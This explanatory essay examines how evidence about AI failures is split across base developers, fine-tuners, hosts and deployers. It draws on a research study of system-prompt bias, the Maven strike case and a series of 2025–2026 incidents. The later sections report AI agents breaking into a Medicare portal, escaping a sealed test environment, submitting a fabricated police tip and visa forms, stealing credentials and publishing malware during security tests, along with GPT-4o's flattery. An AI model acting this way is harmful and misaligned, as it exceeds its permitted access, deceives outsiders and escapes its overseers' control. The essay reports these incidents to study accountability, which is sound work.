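# Who can see an AI failure when a model passes through many hands

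## Who handles a model between training and use?

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations, models and datasets that produce one AI product. A chatbot on a clinic's website, for instance, may depend on a language model that one company trained, another adapted and a third runs on its computers, while the clinic wrote the chatbot's instructions. If the chatbot harms someone, each of these organisations holds some of the evidence about the cause, and often none has all of it.

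A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts, and on the text it receives during use. An organisation can therefore influence the answers by changing the weights or the input text.

### What each party adds

The base developer, the organisation that trains the general-purpose model others build on, first sets the model's weights through pretraining. The model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. By the end, the model can reproduce grammar, many facts and a fair number of the mistakes in its training text. The base developer normally then trains it on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests.

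Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of examples. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* describes it as giving a model a dataset of examples of the customer's specific task. The organisation that does this, the fine-tuner, can adjust all the weights or only some. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers both options. It describes the partial method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality. Either method produces a model that behaves differently from the one the base developer tested.

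Prompting does not change the model's weights. The deployer, the organisation that builds the model into a product and offers it to users, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. The deployer's software may also look up documents relevant to the question and add them to the input. It may connect the model to tools, such as a calculator or an appointment database, whose results are also added as text. The model's final input is therefore one long text with several authors, and the user may have written only one sentence of it.

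The host, which in principle contributes no content, runs the model on its computers and returns the answers. It chooses which version of the weights to load and with what settings, and it may compress the weights to save memory, which can alter some answers. The user contributes the question. An injured outsider, such as a child whose parent measured out a dose that a chatbot suggested, contributes nothing.

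*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the field differently, into infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms, and users and consumers. Including data providers is useful because base developers and fine-tuners often get their data from someone else. But the paper puts companies that fine-tune a model in the same group as companies that only monitor one. That grouping is too coarse for tracing a failure, because only the fine-tuners have changed the weights.

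In a hypothetical case, firm A trains a general-purpose model. Firm B fine-tunes it on pharmacy conversations, and firm C hosts the fine-tuned model. Clinic D adds a system prompt and puts the assistant on its website. A patient asks how much of a medicine to take, and the assistant gives a wrong dose.

Several things could have caused this outcome. A's training text may have contained an outdated dosing table. B's pharmacy conversations may have almost all been about adults, while the patient is fourteen. C may have loaded an older version of B's model than the one D tested. D may have instructed the assistant to keep its answers short and not to send people to the telephone line. Two of these may also have combined to cause the outcome when each would have been harmless alone, which makes the cause much harder to identify than it looks.

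### Three ways to get access to a model

How far apart the parties stand depends on how the model reaches the deployer.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can change them | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an API | The base developer or its cloud partner | The base developer | The base developer or its cloud partner |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's own service | The base developer | The base developer's system, using the customer's data | The base developer |
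| Open weights run elsewhere | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with suitable computers, or a hosting company |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends text to the provider, whose computers run the model and return the answer, so the customer never possesses the model. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, described a market in which providers made few if any checks on who their customers were or what they intended, gave at least the smaller customers a standard-form contract, and charged for each request.

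Fine-tuning a model on the developer's own service gives the customer less control than it appears to. In the sample code of Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer names a source model and the location of a training file, waits for the job to finish, and gets back the tuned model's name and an address for reaching it. If firm B worked this way, it would know its pharmacy conversations thoroughly but have no copy of the tuned weights.

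Such a model also lasts only as long as its base model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists the models and services it is retiring, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on May 7, 2026 and will accept no new jobs even from active customers from January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. It scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on October 23, 2026. A Google customer described a similar problem in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on a Google developer forum. The customer had tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models in production that faced a shutdown date of June 17, 2026, and no newer Gemini model was available to tune. A shutdown forces the business to migrate, but it is a bigger problem for anyone investigating a complaint, because the model that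 gave the bad answer may no longer be available to test. OpenAI does mention that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date.

With open weights, the base developer publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run or change it. After the download, nobody needs the developer's permission or computers, and the developer may never learn what became of the model. The weights can also be held on a cloud company's machines instead of the deployer's. Google Cloud, for example, offers to tune Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The clinic case is closest to the open-weights arrangement, since A published its weights, B altered them, and C runs them.

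### How many organisations are involved

Firms seldom have only one role. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI does research, provides models to other firms and deploys its own chatbot. A cloud company may train models, host its competitors' models and sell finished applications. If A, B and C were one company, it would hold much of the technical evidence about the wrong dose. That would make it simpler to search for the cause, but the patient would depend on that company's willingness to look.

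Chains can also be longer than a customer would guess. In one entry in Cen and colleagues' dataset, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. Cobbe and colleagues describe exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. A student whom the software wrongly flags would have little reason to think Amazon was involved.

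The same dataset, from November 2026, provides the best available estimate of the whole network's size. The researchers started with 36 large model providers and searched Google for each one, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract the relationships described in the pages they found. From more than 13,000 documents, they identified about 9,700 actors. After they removed actors that appeared fewer than three times, along with unclear or irrelevant entries, 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remained.

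The count of links includes repeats, because a relationship is counted again in every month in which a document reports it. Documents connect Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, in 48 separate months. Links can also include investments and lawsuits, which don't pass a model from one firm to another. When the count is limited to established ties between companies that concern AI models, 1,204 companies remain, and the best-connected tenth hold about 85 per cent of the ties. So a small number of firms are upstream of a very large number of products.

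The extraction seems fairly reliable. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand and confirmed 45 in every field; they could no longer check the sources of four, and one entry listed an agreed relationship as merely proposed. Coverage is weaker. The pages are public and mostly in English, about 80 per cent of the links appear in only one document, and confidential deals are missing. Because the search began with model providers, the map is densest around them and sparser near the clinics, shops and schools where people get hurt. D's contract with C would almost certainly not be on it. The real network is surely larger than the map, but we can't tell from public documents how much larger.

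### Many hands, and how far each can see

Political theorists called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands before computer scientists needed a name for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used the term for government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the organisation collectively, but Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. The alternative was to keep judging individuals, using tests of causation and will.

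Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds a person responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The standard causal test requires a but-for cause, a factor without which the harm would not have happened. This test excuses people too easily, because "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in a large organisation, and if it excuses one person it excuses each of the others too, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Suppose B's training data and an outdated leaflet that D's software retrieved would each have produced the wrong dose on its own. Neither is a but-for cause, but both count as causes under the looser test.

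Similarly, ignorance excuses an executive only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee a particular mistake is no excuse if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. This matters for AI because every firm in a chain can truthfully say that it did not know what the others were doing.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem into computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) restates the four levels at which it operates. Companies write software without any one person answering for all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers build separate modules, often on top of other people's code. Whole systems depend on other systems that may be unreliable. Hardware failures can be hard to tell apart from faults in the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's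 *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that tracing an accident involving computers usually leads in many directions, because a single error is seldom the only cause.

Machine learning complicates this further because a pretrained model that a company uses as a component is already the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues also note that developers design such models for general purposes, while customers use them for specific ones. If A never stated what its model was suitable for, it may deserve some of the blame for the wrong dose. Cooper and colleagues are still fairly optimistic, and regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address. Whether they are right is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what evidence survives and who can access it.

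Cobbe and colleagues argue that the older picture, in which a team or company produces a system, perhaps with parts from elsewhere, and then hands over a finished product, had become too narrow. With AI services, each firm keeps control of its own component and supplies it continuously, so the components are combined anew each time data flows through the chain. The firms in the chain also change. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues reported that customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's cloud. Data from Cen and colleagues now show OpenAI serving its models through Google's cloud as well.

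Cobbe and colleagues' main addition is the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation cannot see who else is involved or what they do. A firm generally knows the parties it deals with directly and may know whom those parties deal with in turn, but it may have no way of finding out who is involved beyond that. Even when firms know who is involved, providers tend not to know how customers use their models, and customers tend to lack information about how the provider trained and tested them. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no organisation knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks properly. Checking customers' identities and monitoring for misuse would help, but in their view only across a step or two of the chain.

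They reason from how cloud services and contracts work and do not measure how far particular firms can see, so "one or two steps" is best read as a rule of thumb. Still, it exposes a difficulty with Thompson's remedy, which is to give named overseers the job of finding and correcting faults in an organisation's structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect it. A government or an oil company has someone with the authority to appoint these overseers, but A, B, C and D have no one who can appoint them for all four. According to Hopkins and colleagues, the downstream firm tends to blame the model it bought, the upstream firm tends to blame the way the customer built the model in, and the injured person goes from one support desk to the next.

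The case of the patient with the wrong dose raises three questions: who can observe the failure, who can attribute it, and who should pay, especially if nobody manages to explain it. Observability is the practical ability to notice that the assistant is giving wrong doses and to obtain the evidence needed to explain why. Attribution means explaining this particular answer by finding how far pretraining, fine-tuning, prompting or hosting contributed to it. The answer to each question may well be a different party. The clinic may hear the complaint first, the explanation may require records that only A or B has, and the patient, who has the most reason to want an explanation, may have only a screenshot.

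## What can each party see when a model does harm?

Someone trying to explain the wrong dose would want eight things: the training data, the weights, the full text the model received, the conversation, any reasoning the model wrote before answering, its tool calls, the exact version running, and what happened to the patient. Nobody in the clinic's chain has all eight. The table lists who can normally access each one. "Provider" means whoever runs the model, either the base developer or its cloud partner.

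| Evidence | Use through an API | Fine-tuning on the developer's own service | Open weights run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Base developer | Base developer; the fine-tuner has its own examples | Base developer, unless it published the data; the fine-tuner has its own examples |
| Weights | Provider | Provider | Anyone for the base model; fine-tuner and host for the tuned one |
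| Full input text | Provider; the deployer has all but the provider's own instructions | Same as for an API | Host; the deployer has the parts it sent |
| Conversation | User, deployer, provider | Same as for an API | User, deployer, host |
| Hidden reasoning | Provider; the deployer if the provider passes it on | Same as for an API | Host; the deployer if the host passes it on |
| Tool calls | Deployer; the provider sees requests and results as text | Same as for an API | Deployer; the host sees requests and results as text |
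| Model version | Provider; the deployer sees a name | Same as for an API | Host; the deployer if the host tells it |
| Real-world outcome | User or injured outsider; the deployer if someone complains | Same as for an API | Same as for an API |

These entries describe access at the moment the model answers. A month later, several of them may be empty.

### From the developer to the patient

Firm A, the base developer, knows what went into pretraining, how the model did in A's own tests and what kinds of mistake it tends to make. It doesn't know that a clinic is using the model to answer questions about medicines. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same split between developers and the organisations that finally put models to work. (They call such an organisation the "user" and keep "deployer" for firms that adapt a model along the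 way, so in their vocabulary the clinic is a user and B is a deployer.)

If A ran the model itself and sold access through an API, it would also receive every question and answer. The text alone wouldn't show that a confident reply about a medicine was wrong for this patient. To notice the error, someone at A would have to read the exchange and know the patient's age.

Firm B knows its pharmacy conversations and could search them for children's doses in an afternoon. But if it bought them from a data company, it might not know whether pharmacists or a chatbot wrote them. Hopkins and colleagues point out that firms increasingly train models on the output of other models, and that nothing in this output identifies its source. After B hands over the tuned weights, it sees no patients' questions unless C or D agrees to share them.

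Every word passes through firm C's computers, but C has little reason to understand any of it. C can say which weights it loaded and with what settings. If it kept a copy of the exchange, it could probably find it from a time and an account number, but it has no reason to search unless someone outside the firm complains.

Clinic D has the best view of the event. It knows its own prompt, documents and tools, and it will probably receive the complaint. But it has no information about how the model came to behave as it does. D could ask for this information. Hopkins and colleagues note that large business customers can influence their model suppliers, but a single clinic on a standard-form contract has much less bargaining power. It also can't easily threaten to leave, because moving an application built around one model's quirks can be expensive. Reed and colleagues add that the firms adapting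 models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, so D or B might not be able to interpret A's test results even if A sent them.

The patient can see the question, the answer and the outcome. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would let the patient request a copy of the personal data the clinic holds about them, which could include the conversation. That request wouldn't normally give them the model's weights or A's training data.

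The hidden reasoning listed in the table is the working that many recent models write out before they answer. A provider can withhold this text from customers or pass on only a summary. Even the full text is not a dependable explanation of the answer. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be plausible without having any necessary connection to the truth. The text may still contain useful clues, such as a misread age.

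Tool calls are easier to interpret, but they can reach systems outside the chain. Reed and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents, which are AI systems that choose their own steps towards a goal, call on other AI systems for help and act directly on outside services. Suppose the clinic's assistant asked another company's agent to check the dose. That company's model, instructions and records would then be part of the explanation for any harm, but D would see only the agent's reply.

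How the model reaches the deployer largely determines who has the technical evidence. With an API, the provider holds almost all of it, and the clinic can test the model only by sending it more questions. If B fine-tunes the model on the developer's own service, the provider also has B's training file along with the weights. With open weights, B and C can inspect the tuned model, test it for as long as they like and keep a copy of the exact version. But they can't see A's training data unless A published it, and A can't see how the model is used, so it is less likely to notice a pattern across many customers.

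### Instructions that nobody reads whole

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's instructions as layers. The base developer can put standing instructions at the top, deployers add theirs, and the user's message comes last and has the lowest priority. OpenAI's published rules for its chat models follow this order. A deployer can add to the instructions above its own but can't read them, and the user normally sees neither the developer's instructions nor the deployers'.

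Neumann and colleagues conclude that each organisation in the chain can see only what it contributed. That is a fair description of every organisation except the one running the model, for which it seems too strong, because that organisation's computers have to join the layers before the model can process them. Asking the model to reveal its instructions doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft suggests that its Azure OpenAI customers use a system prompt telling the model to decline such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent". Neumann and colleagues therefore treat a model's answers about its own prompt as unreliable.

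Researchers tested how much the placement of information matters in six commercial models, a flagship and a cheaper one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All six are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers wrote 50 descriptions of people, such as "Black", "atheist" or "union leader", in six categories based on the data that the GDPR specially protects. They then told the model who it was talking to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Some runs named the group, others only hinted at it through the person's likes, habits and values, and a control run gave no such information.

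In one experiment, the models wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences. A separate language model scored how negative each description was. For every group described, the researchers took the highest score that any audience received and subtracted the lowest. To use invented numbers, if the harshest description of centrists scored 0.7 and the mildest 0.2, the bias for centrists would be 0.5. They averaged this figure over all 50 groups, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. These were the differences when they named the audience outright:

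| Developer | Cheaper model | Flagship model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

A positive number means that descriptions varied more with the audience when the system prompt identified it. Neumann and colleagues write that this happened in every model, but GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference. The gap was larger for the flagship in all three families. When the prompts only hinted at the audience, the gaps shrank for Anthropic's and Google's models, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B the gap reversed slightly, to −0.041.

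When a system prompt told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was talking to a socialist, the model described centrists as people who call themselves moderate while helping to preserve economic inequality. When the system prompt said the user was a nationalist, the model described centrists as lacking courage. When the socialist and the nationalist instead introduced themselves in the user's message, the model gave both almost the same neutral description.

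For the other experiment, on decisions, the researchers wrote 40 scenarios in eight areas, including healthcare, disaster response and financial services, and asked the models to rank four cases in each scenario by priority. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In an organ transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and wrote its reasons in a caricature of Black American speech. Four cases make six pairs, of which five kept their order and one switched, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

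When the group was named outright, system prompts moved the rankings further from the control run than user messages did in five of the six models, all but Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the group was hinted at, user messages moved them further in the flagship models. The results on decisions are therefore less consistent than those on descriptions. Neumann and colleagues also found that system prompts and user messages could move the rankings by similar amounts but in different ways, which a comparison with the control run alone would miss.

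In the system-prompt runs, the model received the description along with an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". In the user-message runs, the person only said "I am" followed by the description. Some of the difference in results, perhaps a lot of it, may come from that extra instruction and not from the position of the information. The bias measure also depends on the most extreme audiences, and it captures how much descriptions vary, not how negative they are on average. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that their categories simplify people's identities and that they did not judge which answers were right. They could set the deployer's layer of instructions but couldn't see the developers' layers, so they saw no more than any other customer would.

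The wording problem matters less for the clinic than for the paper's main claim, because a hidden sentence changed answers in ways that the person reading them could not notice, whether its position or its wording caused the change. A line in D's prompt saying that the assistant is talking to adults could conceivably affect a dose in the same way, although nobody tested that here. Neumann and colleagues want auditors to examine system prompts along with training data and outputs. D could give an auditor its own prompt right away, but it would need the cooperation of whoever runs the model to supply the rest.

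### Why the evidence is missing

Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays within separate firms, though they infer this and don't measure it. They also give two reasons unrelated to secrecy. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk, and a risk may arise only when one firm's component interacts with another's. For example, A may not know that its model shortens safety warnings when B's training is combined with D's request for brief answers. In that case, forcing A to publish everything it knew would not reveal the problem.

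Contracts determine what information each party can demand. D's agreement with C might entitle D to copies of its own traffic but not to learn which settings C used. B might have promised nothing to A's other customers, since open weights can change hands without negotiation. A contractual right to information can also be enforced only against the other party to the contract. If C rents its computers from a larger cloud company, D may have no agreement with that company and no way to demand its records.

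Privacy law restricts the keeping and sharing of records that an investigation may need. A conversation about a child's medicine is health data, to which the GDPR gives special protection, and the regulation also requires organisations to keep identifiable personal data no longer than their purposes need. D would need a legal basis to send a year of transcripts to A and B so that they could look for patterns. Removing names might not be enough if the details of an illness identify the patient.

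Retention, or how long a provider keeps the text that passes through its service, also affects what the provider can see later. If C deletes requests and answers after 30 days and the patient's parent complains after six weeks, C no longer has any record of the exchange, even though it processed all of it. Under a zero-retention arrangement, the provider discards the text once it has returned the answer, so even an investigator who arrived the same afternoon would find no record. Businesses that handle confidential material have good reasons to want this, and patients may want it too. But someone then has to decide whether to keep evidence before anyone knows that it will matter, and that person may be thinking only about privacy or storage costs.

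With zero retention at C, D can still keep its own copy, but it will be the only one. That copy won't include the provider's instructions or any reasoning that C withheld, because D never had them. Its usefulness also depends on what D records.

### Claude in the Maven system

A customer's own network can shut out the developer completely. Scientific American reported that in late 2024 Anthropic made its Claude models available on a platform belonging to Palantir, a data-analysis company, with clearance for material up to "secret". Claude became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and rank potential targets. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models). Palantir was therefore hosting the model as well as building the product.

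On February 28, 2026, the first day of US operations in Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. The blasts killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). US Central Command was using Maven in the campaign and reported striking 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

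In June, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a role in the strike on the school. He replied that Anthropic lacked access and that he didn't know "what role Claude or any other AI had" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). But he also said that the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision" and he thought that principle "was obeyed here".

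The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that these statements are hard to reconcile, since someone who doesn't know how the model was used can't know whether the military followed the principle. The objection is right that Amodei couldn't have known this. He may have inferred it from how the US military normally approves strikes, which would be a sensible guess but not something Anthropic had observed.

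Anthropic had already told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic*. The company was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, which rested on the complaint that it was interfering in how the military could use its technology. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* also presents the filing as a rebuttal of that complaint. The claim of having no visibility was useful to Anthropic in court, so outsiders should be a little careful with it, although nothing in the public accounts contradicts it. Claude's weights are not open, yet Anthropic apparently saw no more of the model's use on the classified network than A sees of the clinic's use.

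Anthropic also told the court that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. Such tests might reveal that a model tends to trust old data, but they can't show what it produced on a particular morning in February. If anyone kept a record of that output, Palantir or the military would have it.

*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts an October television interview in which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, rejected the idea that AI picks the targets and described targeting as a process. He also said that with AI one person can plan a thousand strikes in four hours, work that once took 50 people two weeks. That is under 15 seconds of planning per strike, though other people may review the targets separately.

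Accounts of what went wrong differ. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders say the Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab was probably on a target list the US had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. On this account, Claude may have had little or nothing to do with the error. Torpey describes comments from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed over-reliance on Palantir's technology among a series of preventable failures. Both accounts could be true if the error began in an old file and staff then trusted the software that displayed it. Over-reliance on Maven wouldn't establish that Claude contributed, because the system also used other AI tools.

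Sankar said that by October the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the people building applications on the system chose among them. Anyone reconstructing a decision would therefore need to know which model the application was using that day. Even the military may not have that information. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about a civilian's death in another strike, a US military spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

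## Who noticed first in real incidents, and who was told?

In most of the well-documented AI failures of 2025 and 2026, a single company trained the model, ran it and wrote its instructions, so it had almost all the evidence from the start. These cases were simpler than the clinic's chain, but it still often took weeks or months for anyone to notice the failure or find the cause.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time to discovery | Who held the decisive evidence | Cause given | What an outsider could check |
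|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Users | A few days | OpenAI | Several changes to training | The behaviour |
| Grok's outbursts, May and July 2025 | Users | Hours | xAI | An altered prompt, then faulty code | The behaviour and, later, published prompts |
| Claude's serving faults, August 2025 | Users | Weeks to find the causes | Anthropic | Three hosting bugs | Very little |
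| Deloitte's report for an Australian department, 2025 | Academics | Weeks | Deloitte and the department | Use of generative AI | The false references |
| Claude in another firm's security tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to three months | Anthropic and its testing partner | Misconfigured internet access | Little without the logs |
| OpenAI's agent in a Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | 54 days | OpenAI | A flaw in the portal and an agent without the usual safeguards | The flaw |
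| Claude's false police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | 72 days | Anthropic | Instructions that didn't forbid submitting forms | The tip |

### Failures that users could see

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed poor ideas. Users posted examples over the weekend, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. The company's tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI later blamed a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anyone with an account could confirm the flattery, but only OpenAI could undo the changes one at a time to see which mattered.

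Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people in public on the social network X, so its failures are easy to see. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and began publishing its prompts. In July Grok praised Hitler. xAI blamed a code update that had fed the bot old instructions for 16 hours, and said that the underlying model was not at fault. Published prompts are useful, but outsiders can't confirm from them which text the model received when it wrote a particular post.

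Complaints helped much less in August 2025, when users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. The company found three bugs in how it served the models, the earliest dating from August 5, and published an explanation in mid-September. The bugs had different symptoms on different hardware, Anthropic's routine tests missed them, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A business using Claude through the API would have seen only that some answers had got worse, and might reasonably have blamed its own prompt and spent those weeks rewriting it.

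### Failures that nobody outside recognised

The incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents that companies were training or testing internally, so there were no customers to complain. The people affected ran other organisations' websites, and they didn't know an AI model had been there.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. The company waited another 29 days to tell Services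 Australia.

It did so by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about a day and a half later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach.

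OpenAI's reason for the delay was that it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the response. The reason is understandable, but the delay kept Services Australia from closing the hole or preserving its own records for a month. Services Australia could confirm for itself that the portal had a flaw, but it depended heavily on OpenAI's logs for what the agent did there, including the assurance that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records.

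The false police tip followed almost the same course. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the police department's dates. On July 18, a Claude model submitted the tip through a public website about unsolved murders. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and alerted the department on October 7. The department's safeguards had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator wasted time on it, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

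The cause Anthropic gave only partly explains the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A ban on forms would have prevented the tip if the model had obeyed it, but the lack of one doesn't explain why the model posed as a witness. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. The invention might have come from the model's training or from a task that called for made-up examples, and we can't tell which from the missing rule.

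Anthropic disclosed the tip along with other incidents on October 9. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that one of the company's models had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. One dated from May and the rest from August, and the department processed none of them. The police and the State Department had therefore received model output weeks or months before they heard from Anthropic, but nothing about a spam message or an incomplete form showed that an AI company was responsible.

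The public saw even less. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the affected organisations and limits the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the omissions meant that outsiders could connect the report to Philadelphia only because the police spoke publicly.

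### One discovery led to the others

These discoveries were connected. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing earlier activity after that incident. Anthropic began a similar search two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic also seems to have found the visa forms and the police tip by searching old logs, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026).

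The companies had the evidence for months but searched for it only after they knew what kind of thing to look for. A low count of incidents before July 2026 is therefore close to meaningless. The delay also suggests that keeping logs achieves little unless someone has the job of reading them.

People who notice a problem may not report it. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed to an admission in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident. An internal team had seen the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody had escalated it. This was almost two months before the public disclosure, and the team apparently didn't understand what it had seen.

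### Two cases with more than one firm

Anthropic's search in July found the best-documented failure involving two companies. It occurred in security exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, supplied the test environments, and Anthropic wrote the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither firm knew about had left the machines connected.

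Claude attacked real targets while looking for fictional ones. In four runs of one exercise, it took credentials from a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, it published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, far quicker than either company's review, but they treated it as ordinary malware and did not alert Anthropic to what its model had done.

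Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and by July 24 had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents known by then came from environments built by the same partner.

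Anthropic had the transcripts and Irregular had built the machines, so together they had the information needed to spot the problem in April. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two firms, and acknowledged that either could have read the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly. Cobbe and colleagues' rule of thumb was that firms can see a step or two along the chain. Both firms missed the relevant fact here, even though it was only one step away and they were in regular contact.

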